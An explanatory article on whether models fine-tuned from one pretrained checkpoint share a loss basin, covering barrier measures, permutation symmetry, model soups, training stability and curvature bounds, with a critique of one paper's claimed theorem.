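# Basins of fine-tuned models around a shared pretrained checkpoint

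## What are a basin, a barrier and a linear connection?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them to make the function do a task well. Two networks of the same design share a basin when every network on the straight line between their weights does the task about as well as they do. Networks trained separately from scratch rarely share a basin, but networks that start from the same pretrained weights usually do. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found this for image classifiers. This pattern matters for understanding why pretraining helps, when two models can be averaged into one, and why training runs that look identical sometimes learn different rules.

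A network's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A network with three weights would be a point in ordinary space. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights and a large language model has billions, so each is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a given set of examples, and it can be pictured as a height at each point. Training by stochastic gradient descent moves the network downhill. At each step, the algorithm takes a small random batch of examples, computes which change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in that direction.

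Most practical training now happens in two stages. Pretraining fits a network to a large, general dataset, and fine-tuning trains it further on a narrower task. For example, Neyshabur and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned on chest X-rays, clip art and line drawings. The weights saved at the end of pretraining are called a checkpoint, and many fine-tuning runs can start from the same one. These runs may differ only in their seed, the random number that determines the order of the data and the starting values of any newly added weights, typically in the output layer.

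### The height of a barrier

Write A and B for the weights of two trained networks. Linear interpolation means building the networks on the line between them,

W(α) = (1 − α)A + αB, with α running from 0 to 1,

and measuring the loss of each. At α = 0 the network is A, at α = 1 it is B, and at α = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two. This takes no training, only evaluation at a series of points.

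The barrier is the most by which the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at the ends:

barrier(A, B) = maximum over α of [ L(W(α)) − ( (1 − α)L(A) + αL(B) ) ].

Suppose A has a loss of 0.40, B a loss of 0.50 and the midpoint network a loss of 0.75. The average of A's and B's losses is 0.45, so the excess at the midpoint is 0.30. The barrier is the largest excess anywhere on the line, so here it is at least 0.30. It can't be negative, because the excess is zero at both ends. Two networks are linearly connected when the barrier between them is zero or negligible.

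Published barriers do not all follow this formula. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) subtracted the plain mean of the two ends and used the error rate instead of the loss. They tested 30 points on each line and counted the ends as connected if the barrier was under 2%. Using the plain mean makes little difference when the ends are about equally good, but otherwise it gives a barrier even where there is no hump. For example, if the loss climbs evenly from 0.40 at one end to 0.50 at the other, the plain mean gives a barrier of 0.05 and the weighted average gives none. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) used the weighted average and extended the measure to every shorter stretch of the line, calling the result the convexity gap.

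### Curved paths and straight ones

Averaging the weights of two networks does not average what they compute. For example, a toy network with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input by a and then by b. Its task is to return the input unchanged, so any pair with a × b = 1 is perfect. The pairs (2, ½) and (½, 2) both qualify, but their midpoint, (1¼, 1¼), multiplies the input by about 1.56 instead of 1. This rise in error along the straight line between the two pairs is a barrier. The curve a × b = 1 also connects them, and the error is zero everywhere along it.

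Real networks behave similarly, as two groups found independently in 2018. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) took pairs of image classifiers trained from different random weights and looked for a path between them with a single bend. They kept the ends fixed and repeatedly picked a random point on the path, adjusting the bend each time to lower the loss at that point. The loss and test error were nearly constant along the finished path. On the straight line between the two networks, the error of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, rose to 90% at the center, the same as guessing. The error of two residual networks, a more modern design, peaked at 80% and 66%.

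Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, reached the same result with a method from molecular physics that moves a chain of intermediate networks toward lower loss. At most 70% of the misclassified images overlapped between two end points, so these were different solutions, unlike the equivalent ones in the toy example. They argue that a large network has enough spare capacity to keep predicting well while many of its weights change, so a low-loss path nearly always exists. They cite earlier work in which high barriers separated the solutions of a network with three hidden neurons but disappeared once it had more.

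Linear connection is a demanding condition because a straight line cannot bend around regions of high error. Frankle and colleagues tested it by training two copies of each network from identical random weights, varying only the order and random alteration of the training images. For every network except the smallest, error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing.

Researchers have since found curved connections between models other than image classifiers. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) built low-loss paths between two image generators and between two small models that match pictures to captions. They tried only one pair of each kind.

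Curved low-loss paths are so common that, if they counted, nearly all good solutions would belong to a single basin and the term would not distinguish between them. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore base their formal definition on straight lines. In this stricter sense, a basin is a region of weight space whose low-loss networks are all linearly connected, though a low-loss curve may still join two basins. Experimenters mostly check pairs of networks, which is somewhat weaker than checking the whole region. Juneja and colleagues point out that three models can have low-loss straight lines between every pair while a mixture of all three still does worse.

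### A basin belongs to a loss and a dataset

The height of the loss landscape at a point in weight space depends on the dataset and the loss function, so changing either one can change the landscape even when the networks' weights stay the same. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) includes this dependence in its notation by writing a low-loss region as a function of the model, the dataset, the loss function and the threshold that counts as low.

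The choice of loss alone can create or remove a barrier. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that very wide networks can be linearly connected even when they were trained independently. Under conditions described in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026), the midpoint network predicts the same labels as an ensemble of the two originals, but its output scores shrink by half with every layer after the first. In a four-layer network, they are an eighth of the originals' average. Accuracy does not suffer, but cross-entropy, the usual training loss, also penalizes low confidence, so it can show a barrier until one scales the scores back up.

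Whether two networks are connected depends just as much on the dataset used to measure their error. Frankle and colleagues split training runs of Inception-v3, a large image classifier, into two copies at various points and compared the finished networks. Copies that separated 16% of the way through training were connected when error was measured on test images. No split point in the experiment produced copies that were connected when error was measured on the training images.

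In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use "basin" differently, to mean the region around one model where random changes to the weights leave its test scores intact. Each ability has its own basin. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the basin for coding was smaller than the one for general knowledge, while in a Mistral model the basin for safe behavior was markedly small. The basins had flat floors when the researchers marked answers right or wrong, but the surface sloped smoothly when they scored the probability the model gave to the answers.

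The most important distinction here is between in-distribution data, which is the same kind as the training data, and out-of-distribution data, which is not. For example, two shoppers learn to pick ripe apples in a shop where ripe apples are red and unripe ones are green. One goes by color and the other by smell. Both would pass a test on any number of apples from the same shop, so an in-distribution test can't reveal the difference between them. On an out-of-distribution test, with a variety that stays green when ripe, the shopper who goes by color fails. Color is a heuristic, a shortcut that gives right answers on most of the training data but wrong answers in some other cases.

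The loss along a path through weight space can likewise behave differently on the two kinds of test. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) joined two small language models by a path with one bend. On the kind of text the models had trained on, the loss along the path rose slightly above the weighted average of the losses at its ends. On a different collection of text, it dipped below that average for part of the path.

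### Reordered neurons

Some barriers exist only because two networks order their neurons differently. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing what it computes. This property is called permutation symmetry, and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 10^55109 such reorderings (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022). Two independently trained networks may therefore have similar detectors in different positions, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated detectors. By reordering one network to match the other, *Git Re-Basin*, the paper that gives this count, removed the barrier between two independently trained residual networks on CIFAR-10. The method tends to need wide networks, and the paper also constructs solutions that no reordering can connect, although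 ordinary training does not seem to find those.

Reordering lowers barriers less for transformers, the design behind current language models, which have further symmetries such as rotations of their internal coordinates. Even after accounting for these, Zhang and colleagues found barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 on the straight line between small GPT-2-style models. A path with a single bend reduced them to between 0.01 and 0.06. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) learned the alignment between larger models. This lowered the barrier from 3.74 to 0.18 for two Pythia-6.9B models, but only from 8.10 to 1.53 for two OLMo-7B models.

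Models with a common checkpoint are much easier to connect linearly, because they inherit the same neurons in the same order. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports no barrier on the line from Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version (the model after further training to follow users' requests), even without aligning their neurons first.

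### Distance, similarity and sharpness

Three other measures appear alongside the barrier. The first is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two networks, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their matching weights. It takes little compute, but it is easy to read too much into it. The two toy networks above are about 2.1 apart yet compute the same function, and reordering the neurons of a large network can move it a long way without changing any output.

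Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares representations, the patterns of internal activity by which networks encode their inputs. One feeds the same inputs to both networks and picks a layer. For each network one then draws up a table of how alike every pair of inputs looks at that layer, and shifts the entries so that each row and column averages zero. With K and M for the two tables,

CKA = ⟨K, M⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖M‖),

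where the top multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their overall sizes. A value of 1 means that the two layers arrange the inputs in the same pattern, and 0 means that the patterns are unrelated. Since the tables record relations between inputs and not the activity of particular neurons, the order of the neurons makes no difference.

Sharpness describes how steeply a single network's loss climbs when its weights change a little. It depends heavily on the direction of the change. Chen and colleagues found that language models tolerate modest steps in nearly all random directions but lose their abilities after a short step in the worst one. Many researchers have linked low sharpness to good performance on new data, but the link is disputed. One reason for caution is that the toy network computes the same function at (2, ½) and (1, 1), yet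 its squared error curves upward more than twice as steeply at (2, ½).

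## Do models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on the same task share a basin?

Image classifiers fine-tuned from one checkpoint on the same task usually share a basin, as long as fine-tuning uses an ordinary learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each training step). Language models have been tested less, and the results are mixed. The earliest evidence is a 2020 experiment by Neyshabur and colleagues, which covered only one network design and four sets of images, though later papers often cite it in support of much broader claims.

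### The 2020 experiment

Neyshabur and colleagues trained ResNet-50 image classifiers, some starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet and others from random weights. They left out batch normalization, a standard part of ResNet-50 that rescales the activations inside the network.

They chose four tasks whose images differ from ImageNet's photographs to varying degrees. Three came from DomainNet, a collection of pictures of the same 345 kinds of object in several styles. These were "real" (photographs), "clipart" (illustrations) and "quickdraw" (rough sketches by players of an online drawing game). The fourth task, CheXpert, involves detecting five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Each training set had 50,000 images.

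For each task, test accuracy showed no barrier along the straight line between the weights of two models fine-tuned in separate runs. Some networks partway along the line were slightly more accurate than either fine-tuned model. Between two models trained from scratch, accuracy fell sharply along the line. The DomainNet models showed the same pattern when measured by loss instead of accuracy.

The CheXpert models overfitted, meaning that after a certain point further training made them worse on new X-rays. The comparison therefore included both the best and the final version from each run. The fine-tuned versions were again connected, while those trained from scratch were not. Even the best and final versions of a single run from scratch had a small barrier between them.

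Starting from the same weights is not enough to keep two models connected; those weights must already have had some training. The scratch-trained models in the earlier comparison had started from different weights, so Neyshabur and colleagues also trained pairs from identical random weights. The barriers became slightly smaller but remained large. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a small residual network at the start of training, changed a single weight in one copy, and trained both on the same images in the same order. The trained copies still had a barrier between them.

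Learning rate could also explain the barriers between models trained from scratch. Training from scratch worked best at a higher rate than fine-tuning did, and a high rate can itself drive models apart. On CheXpert, however, barriers appeared between the scratch models at both a high and a low rate.

The experiment's main limitation is that it compared only two runs per condition, which is enough to show a strong contrast but not to estimate how often a fine-tuning run ends up in a different basin.

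### How alike the connected models are

Neyshabur and colleagues also asked whether the fine-tuned models resembled each other in their mistakes, their representations and their weights.

The evidence that fine-tuned models share more of their mistakes than scratch-trained models is weaker than the paper suggests. On CheXpert, where the two kinds of model were about equally accurate, two fine-tuned models disagreed on 16% to 32% fewer X-rays than two scratch-trained ones across the five conditions. On clipart, the fine-tuned pair had 1,203 images that only one model got right, against 1,631 for the scratch-trained pair. But the scratch-trained models made many more mistakes in total, and the fine-tuned models' mistakes did not overlap more. A fine-tuned model shared about 84% of its mistakes with its partner, compared with about 87% for a scratch-trained model.

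The contrast in representations is much clearer. The researchers measured similarity with CKA, which ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same pattern). ResNet-50 has an initial filter layer followed by four large groups of layers, numbered here from input to output.

| Part of the network | CheXpert, two fine-tuned | CheXpert, two from scratch | Clipart, two fine-tuned | Clipart, two from scratch |
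|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial layer | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.43 | 0.003 |
| Layer 1 | 0.82 | 0.009 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Layer 2 | 0.61 | 0.0004 | 0.43 | 0.009 |
| Layer 3 | 0.41 | 0.0004 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| Layer 4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.001 |

CKA ignores the order of the neurons, so reordering cannot explain the near-zero values between models trained from scratch. The fine-tuned models are more alike at every depth, but in layer 4, just before the output, their similarity is still only 0.16 on CheXpert and 0.12 on clipart. Two models can evidently be linearly connected and still encode an image quite differently by the time they classify it.

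On three of the four datasets, two fine-tuned models were much closer together in weight space than two models trained from scratch. The distances were 193 and 815 on real, 178 and 822 on clipart, and 219 and 777 on quickdraw. On CheXpert, the scratch-trained models were only slightly farther apart than the fine-tuned ones (255 and 200), yet they had a barrier between them and the fine-tuned ones did not. Distance alone therefore does not determine whether two models are connected.

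The distances also show that fine-tuning runs move in partly different directions. On real, a fine-tuned model lay 165 from the checkpoint, and two fine-tuned models lay 193 apart. If both had moved 165 in the same direction, they would have ended at the same point, and if they had moved at right angles, they would have ended about 233 apart. The measured distance lies between these, so the runs shared part of their direction but still differed considerably.

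### A formal definition of the basin

To describe the whole region around two connected models, Neyshabur and colleagues defined an (ε, δ)-basin. It is a convex region of weight space, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. It must also meet three conditions:

- **The floor is nearly level.** For points picked at random from the region, the loss differs from the region's average by no more than ε on average.
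- **The loss rises around the edge.** Pick two random points in the region and follow the line from one through the other until it reaches the edge. Adding random noise of length about δ at that spot brings the loss, on average, to at least 2ε above the region's average.
- **The loss rises straight ahead.** Continuing along the same line past the edge, for a random distance of around δ, has the same effect.

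Without the last two conditions, any small patch of a wide flat area would count as its own basin.

The researchers then estimated the two numbers for each pair of fine-tuned DomainNet models, using the share of misclassified test images as the loss.

| Dataset | Average error in the basin | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 21.1% | 0.0038 | 49.14 |
| Clipart | 21.5% | 0.0054 | 98.28 |
| Quickdraw | 32.9% | 0.0034 | 49.14 |

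On the "real" dataset, for example, error inside the basin typically varied by 0.38 percentage points around its average. Moving about 49 units past the edge, a quarter of the distance between the two models, raised the error by at least 0.76 points. The pairs of models trained from scratch did not share a basin for any reasonable value of ε.

To find the edge of the basin, the researchers extended the line beyond both models. The models were close to the edge, which fits the finding that networks between them were sometimes slightly better than the models themselves. But this locates the edge along only one line in a space with millions of dimensions, so it gives little information about the basin's shape in other directions.

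### Model soups: averaging many models

Averaging the weights of many models is a harder test than joining two, because the result lies in the interior of the region that the models span. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tried this on a much larger scale, fine-tuning one checkpoint many times with different hyperparameters (training settings such as learning rate and length) and averaging the resulting weights into a "soup". A soup takes no more compute to run than a single model.

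In their main experiments, they fine-tuned three pretrained models on ImageNet. They made 72 versions of CLIP and 12 of ALIGN, both pretrained to match pictures with captions, and 58 of ViT-G, a large image model. The most successful recipe, the greedy soup, ranks the models by accuracy on held-out images. It starts with the best and tries the rest in order, keeping each model only if adding it to the average does not lower accuracy.

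The greedy soup included 5 of the CLIP models and beat the best single one by 0.7 percentage points on ImageNet. The ALIGN soup also included 5 models and gained 0.5 points. The ViT-G soup included 14 and reached 90.94%, a record at the time, compared with 90.72% for the single model that did best on the held-out images.

These gains do not show that all of the models shared a basin, since the recipe discards any model that does not help. A discarded model may lie behind a barrier, or it may just be worse than the others.

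The plain average of all 72 CLIP models is more informative, because it involves no selection. It scored 79.97% on ImageNet, between the best single model (80.38%) and the second best (79.89%). On five test sets of unusual images, such as sketches, it averaged 51.45%, compared with 47.83% for the model that did best on ImageNet. If many of the 72 models had been in separate basins, their average would probably have performed very badly.

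Wortsman and colleagues also measured the loss and error of networks on the plane through the checkpoint and two CLIP models fine-tuned from it. With ordinary learning rates, the error formed a single bowl whose lowest point was at none of the three models. In general, averaging two fine-tuned models helped more when they had moved away from the checkpoint in less similar directions.

Models fine-tuned at high learning rates were an exception. When one model's learning rate was ten times the other's, error rose along the line between them. In another comparison, a rate of 10⁻⁴, about three times the usual one, was enough to produce a high barrier. The high-rate models were also less accurate on their own, so the greedy recipe left them out.

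Learning rate may not be the only cause of failure. Some of the ViT-G models were trained with a variant of sharpness-aware minimization, a method that steers training toward flat regions of the loss. Adding them to the soup greatly reduced its accuracy.

The results for text were weaker. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 32 copies each of two language models, BERT and T5, on each of four classification datasets. The greedy soup of BERT models improved on the best single model by 0.7 points on one dataset and 0.5 on another, and made no difference on the other two. For T5, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.4 points. Some of these gains are similar to those on ImageNet, but the tests were much smaller. BERT's 0.7-point gain, measured on 277 sentence pairs, amounts to about two more correct answers. Also, when no second model helps, the recipe keeps only the best single model, so the gain is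 zero. The researchers called these experiments preliminary.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work on image models supports the 2020 finding. Kwok and colleagues transferred a ResNet-50 with a normalization component between two datasets of small photographs. They found that fine-tuning from a fully pretrained checkpoint was far more stable than training from random weights.

*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP by stochastic gradient descent on a single labeled example per class, using different examples in each run. Even on the dataset most prone to overfitting, it measured no loss barrier along the lines between the fine-tuned models. However, the loss was computed on the training images of the two models being connected, so the result does not directly show that accuracy on new images is maintained along the line.

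Few studies have directly measured barriers in current language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo, an open language model, on grade-school math problems. They made two copies, nudged the weights of one during fine-tuning, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Larger and earlier nudges led to higher barriers, and longer pretraining sometimes made the copies diverge more. The paper describes the training dynamics of such models as "severely understudied".

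*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* covers more recent models but compares each instruction-tuned model with its own checkpoint, not with another fine-tuned model. In addition to the Llama and Mistral models already mentioned, two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, showed no barrier. In all four cases, the loss on Wikipedia text declined steadily from the instruction-tuned end to the checkpoint, by less than 0.1 nats in total. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms.)

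Llama-3.2-1B was an exception. The loss along its line rose about 2.68 nats above its value at the instruction-tuned end, which means the probability the model assigns to the correct next token typically falls to about a fifteenth of its value there. Although the paper reports these tests, its discussion section still lists them as future work.

Other studies of large models measured different things. Li and Shen reported barriers between language models trained independently, with no shared checkpoint. Chen and colleagues followed the direction from Qwen2.5-7B toward fine-tuned versions of it but did not examine the line between two fine-tuned versions.

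None of these experiments repeats the 2020 test on a current language model by comparing two ordinary fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed. Juneja and colleagues ran that test on BERT, an older and much smaller model, and found that the runs sometimes ended in different basins.

### How an observation became a "theorem"

Despite these gaps, researchers now often treat the shared basin as an established property of fine-tuned models in general. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) write that models with a common pretrained checkpoint "tend to reside within the same loss basin". That wording allows for exceptions, but the survey credits the finding to Frankle and colleagues, who split runs partway through training from scratch and did not test fine-tuning. The survey adds no barrier measurements on language models.

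Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, make the much stronger claim that any two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay in the checkpoint's basin, even if their tasks or hyperparameters differ. They present this as "Theorem 1" and attribute it to Neyshabur and colleagues. They use it to justify their method, which interpolates between an "Instruct" version of a language model that answers quickly and a "Thinking" version that reasons at length first, adjusting the mixture for each question.

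The 2020 paper reports measurements on one network design and four image datasets. It does not prove such a theorem, and it cautions that transfer learning works differently for text. The part about hyperparameters is also false as a general rule, because Wortsman and colleagues had already found barriers at high learning rates.

Yang and colleagues then derive the corollary that two models from the same checkpoint must be linearly connected. They argue that a basin is a connected region of low loss and both models lie in it, so the straight line between them stays inside it. This conclusion follows only if the basin is roughly convex near the models, which they assume in a parenthesis.

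That assumption is what needs to be proved. The toy network with two weights is a counterexample, because its perfect solutions form a connected curve but a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. Under the 2020 definition, which requires a basin to be convex, the "theorem" already includes the claim that the line between the models stays in the basin, so the corollary adds nothing.

Yang and colleagues cite a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer as evidence that their two models share a basin. Cosine similarity measures how closely two sets of weights point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same, but it does not measure loss. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports average similarities of 0.990 to 0.995 in every block of layers between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, yet the loss between them rose by 2.68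 nats.

The interpolated models' accuracy is better evidence than the theorem. Across five math benchmarks, the Instruct version of Qwen3-4B averaged 78.4% and the Thinking version 88.2%. An equal mixture of the two scored 85.3%, slightly above their midpoint, and a mixture with 70% of the weight on the Thinking version scored 89.9%, higher than either model alone.

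## Why does a shared starting point keep fine-tuned models connected?

There are two main explanations. The stability explanation is that pretraining takes a network past an early, chaotic period of training, after which small differences between runs no longer lead to different basins. The geometric explanation is that fine-tuned models lie close together, and the loss can't rise far over a short distance where it curves only mildly. The two are compatible, and both fit small image classifiers fairly well, but neither accounts for all of the results, especially those from language models.

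### Copying a run partway through training

Frankle and colleagues tested stability in 2020 with a method they call instability analysis. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with its own random data order and image alterations. Then they measured the barrier between the finished copies. By repeating this with copies made at different steps, they could tell when the randomness of training stops affecting which basin the network reaches.

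LeNet, a simple classifier of handwritten digits, was stable from the first step. The other networks became stable later, though still early in training. The table gives the point from which the barrier in test error stayed under 2%.

| Network and data | Copies stay connected from | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training | about 20% | 6.3% |
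| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 55% | 24% |

These networks still had a lot to learn when they became stable. At that point, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 were still closer to their random starting weights than to their final ones.

Copies made later also have less training left to drift apart, which alone could produce the same pattern. To test this, Frankle and colleagues gave each pair of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 copies a full-length training run, with the learning rate reset to its starting value. The barriers were indistinguishable from those measured before. This control resembles fine-tuning in that a trained network begins a new run, but here the task stayed the same.

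Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, tracked how an error barrier formed between copies of ResNet-20. When they made the copies before any training, a wide region of high error separated them throughout. Copies made after one or two passes through the data went downhill together at first, but a lower barrier formed between them within 10 to 20 further passes. Copies made after 15 passes had only a small barrier between them. The paper compares the copies to two hikers descending a mountain in fog. Hikers who separate near the summit may end up on opposite sides of the mountain, but those who separate lower down will probably reach the same valley.

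Saying that fine-tuned models are connected because fine-tuning is stable risks being circular, since a network counts as stable if its copies end up linearly connected. A more useful explanation is that stability builds up during training, so a pretrained network already has it. If that is right, longer pretraining should make fine-tuning more stable, which can be tested.

### How small a difference separates two runs

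In Frankle and colleagues' experiments, the copies were trained on different data from the moment they separated. These ongoing random differences make it hard to tell how sensitive the network itself is. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok and colleagues removed that randomness, so that two copies left alone would finish training identical. They then nudged one copy's weights once, at a chosen moment, and measured the barrier in training loss between the two copies at the end of training.

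The experiments used two kinds of nudge. One imitated a single extra training step on a random batch of images, and the other was random noise spread over all directions. The size of each nudge is given as a percentage of the scale of the network's random starting weights.

At the start of training, a change of 0.01% created a high barrier between two copies of ResNet-20. Changing a single weight by less than the noise that ordinary hardware adds to the calculations also created a barrier.

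The sensitivity faded quickly. The same nudges produced much lower barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training, around step 125 of 25,000. Halfway through, only nudges of about 10% still produced any barrier. The network's tolerance kept growing throughout training, with no sharp cutoff.

At the start of training, the direction of the perturbation mattered little, and both random noise and an extra training step produced high barriers. Later, random noise produced lower barriers than an extra training step of the same size.

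Copies with barriers between them seem to have learned different functions, rather than the same function with its neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues applied the matching method from *Git Re-Basin* to the finished copies, and the barriers did not fall. Copies with higher barriers between them also had less similar representations.

Lengthening the warm-up, the opening period in which the learning rate rises gradually, reduced the sensitivity, as did using a wider network with fewer layers. Doing both helped more but did not eliminate the barriers caused by the earliest nudges. The paper contradicts itself on batch size. The main text reports that larger batches improve stability, but the appendix reports that they raise barriers.

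### Why a small gap can grow

A simple calculation shows how training could magnify a tiny difference. The calculation uses curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes along a direction. Curvature is positive where the loss bends upward, as in a bowl, and negative where it bends downward, as on a hilltop.

Suppose two copies differ by a small gap in a direction with curvature h. Each training step moves a copy downhill by the learning rate η times the slope. The slopes at the two copies differ by about h times the gap, so after one step

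new gap ≈ (1 − ηh) × old gap.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the gap shrinks by a tenth at every step and almost vanishes within 100 steps. With a curvature of −1, it grows by a tenth at every step and is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. A curvature above 2/η also makes the gap grow, because each step takes a copy past the bottom of the bowl and leaves it farther from the bottom than before.

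This would explain early chaos if networks began training in regions of negative or very high curvature and later left them. But the gap should then grow exponentially while the networks remain in those regions. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in ResNet-20 and found it in neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier, and they leave the mechanism open.

### Does longer pretraining make fine-tuning more stable?

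In small image classifiers, fine-tuned copies are more likely to stay connected after longer pretraining. Kwok and colleagues transferred ResNet-50 in both directions between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. When fine-tuning began from a checkpoint saved 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the copies separated almost as readily as in training from scratch. From late checkpoints, nudges of up to 1% led to barriers of at most about 0.01. Going from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse, so the choice of tasks also matters.

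Larger image models complicate the pattern. In one comparison, two versions of a vision transformer, an image model built like a language model, had both been trained on the same large image collection, and one had then been trained further on standard ImageNet. Fine-tuning from that one gave barriers about ten times as high. This is only one pair of models, and the further training changed the data as well as the amount of training.

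The clearest exceptions are language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a version of BERT on five text classification tasks, starting from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. More pretraining did not consistently improve stability. The last checkpoint produced the highest barriers of the three on two tasks, QNLI (judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

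Despite this instability, the last checkpoint had the highest accuracy after fine-tuning on QNLI, at 91% compared with 89% and 84% for the earlier ones. Kwok and colleagues speculate that it had overfitted to its pretraining text and become brittle, noting that before fine-tuning it was less accurate on these tasks than the earlier checkpoints. But the three scores on QNLI were 44%, 52% and 54%, and guessing gives about 50%, so they provide little support for the idea.

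The OLMo experiment had a similar result. It compared checkpoints of a version with about a billion weights after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Later checkpoints led to higher barriers. All of the fine-tuning results average only two runs per condition, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the results are enough to rule out the general claim that more pretraining brings more stability.

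### How distance and curvature limit a barrier

The geometric explanation starts from a limit on how high a barrier can be. Let D be the distance between models A and B, and suppose that the curvature along the line between them is never below −m. Then

barrier(A, B) ≤ mD² / 8.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Let E(α) be the excess, the amount by which the loss at W(α) exceeds the weighted average of the losses at the ends. It is zero at both ends, and the barrier is its highest value.
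2. The weighted average is a straight line, so subtracting it does not change the curvature. Since α runs from 0 to 1 over a distance D, the curvature of E with respect to α is at least −mD².
3. The parabola P(α) = ½mD²α(1 − α) is also zero at both ends, and its curvature is exactly −mD² everywhere.
4. The difference E − P therefore never bends downward. A curve that is zero at both ends and never bends downward can't rise above zero in between, so E is never higher than P. The parabola peaks at α = ½, where its height is mD²/8.

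For example, if m = 0.001, the barrier at a distance of 20 can be at most 0.001 × 400 / 8 = 0.05. At a distance of 80, which is four times as far, the limit is 0.001 × 6,400 / 8 = 0.8, or sixteen times as high.

If the curvature is never negative along the line, m is zero and there can be no barrier, even in a steep-sided valley. Negative curvature on the line need not be near the trained models. A model at a minimum of the loss has no negative curvature around it in any direction, so examining the two models alone can't rule out a barrier between them.

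Singh and colleagues nevertheless estimate the barrier from the curvature at the two ends. Their formula assumes that both models are at a minimum and estimates the excess loss at the midpoint as hD²/8, where h is the curvature along the line at each model. The limit above has a similar form, but m measures negative curvature, while h is positive. They reason that if the loss curves upward from both A and B, it must turn over somewhere in between, and that it is likely to rise higher if it climbs more sharply at first. The estimates were roughly the right size for copies of an image classifier saved at different points in training.

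The two calculations give different results for a toy loss from the same paper, (x + 1)²(x − 1)². This loss has minima at −1 and 1 and a height of 1 halfway between them, so the barrier is 1. The curvature is 8 at each minimum and falls to −4 at the midpoint. The distance is 2, so the estimate from the ends is 8 × 4 / 8 = 4, which is four times too high. The upper limit from the negative curvature is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2. This limit holds for any smooth loss, but calculating it requires knowing the curvature along the whole line.

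### Do the measured distances fit?

The limit on the barrier between two models grows with the square of the distance between them, so the distances that Neyshabur and colleagues reported in 2020 give a rough test. On the three DomainNet datasets, two models trained from scratch were about four times as far apart as two fine-tuned ones. If the curvature were equal, the limit for the models trained from scratch would be 13 to 21 times as high. This fits the barriers found between those models, but only loosely, because a high limit allows a barrier without guaranteeing one.

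CheXpert is a harder case, because the scratch-trained models had barriers despite being only about 1.3 times as far apart as the fine-tuned ones, which raises the limit by a factor of just 1.6. For a barrier of 1, the curvature would have to reach −0.00012 somewhere on the line between the scratch-trained models, which are 255 apart, and −0.0002 on the line between the fine-tuned models, which are 200 apart. These values are so close that distance can explain little of the difference in barriers. Most of it must come from differences in how the loss curves along the two lines.

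Copies of a single run can also be far apart and still connected. In Frankle and colleagues' experiments, when ResNet-20 and VGG-16 became stable, the finished copies were more than half as far apart as a network travels in its whole training. Copies made later in training ended up gradually closer together, with no sudden change at the point where they became connected. The barrier also fell gradually, so this is not strong evidence against the distance account, but it does mean that no particular distance marks the edge of a basin.

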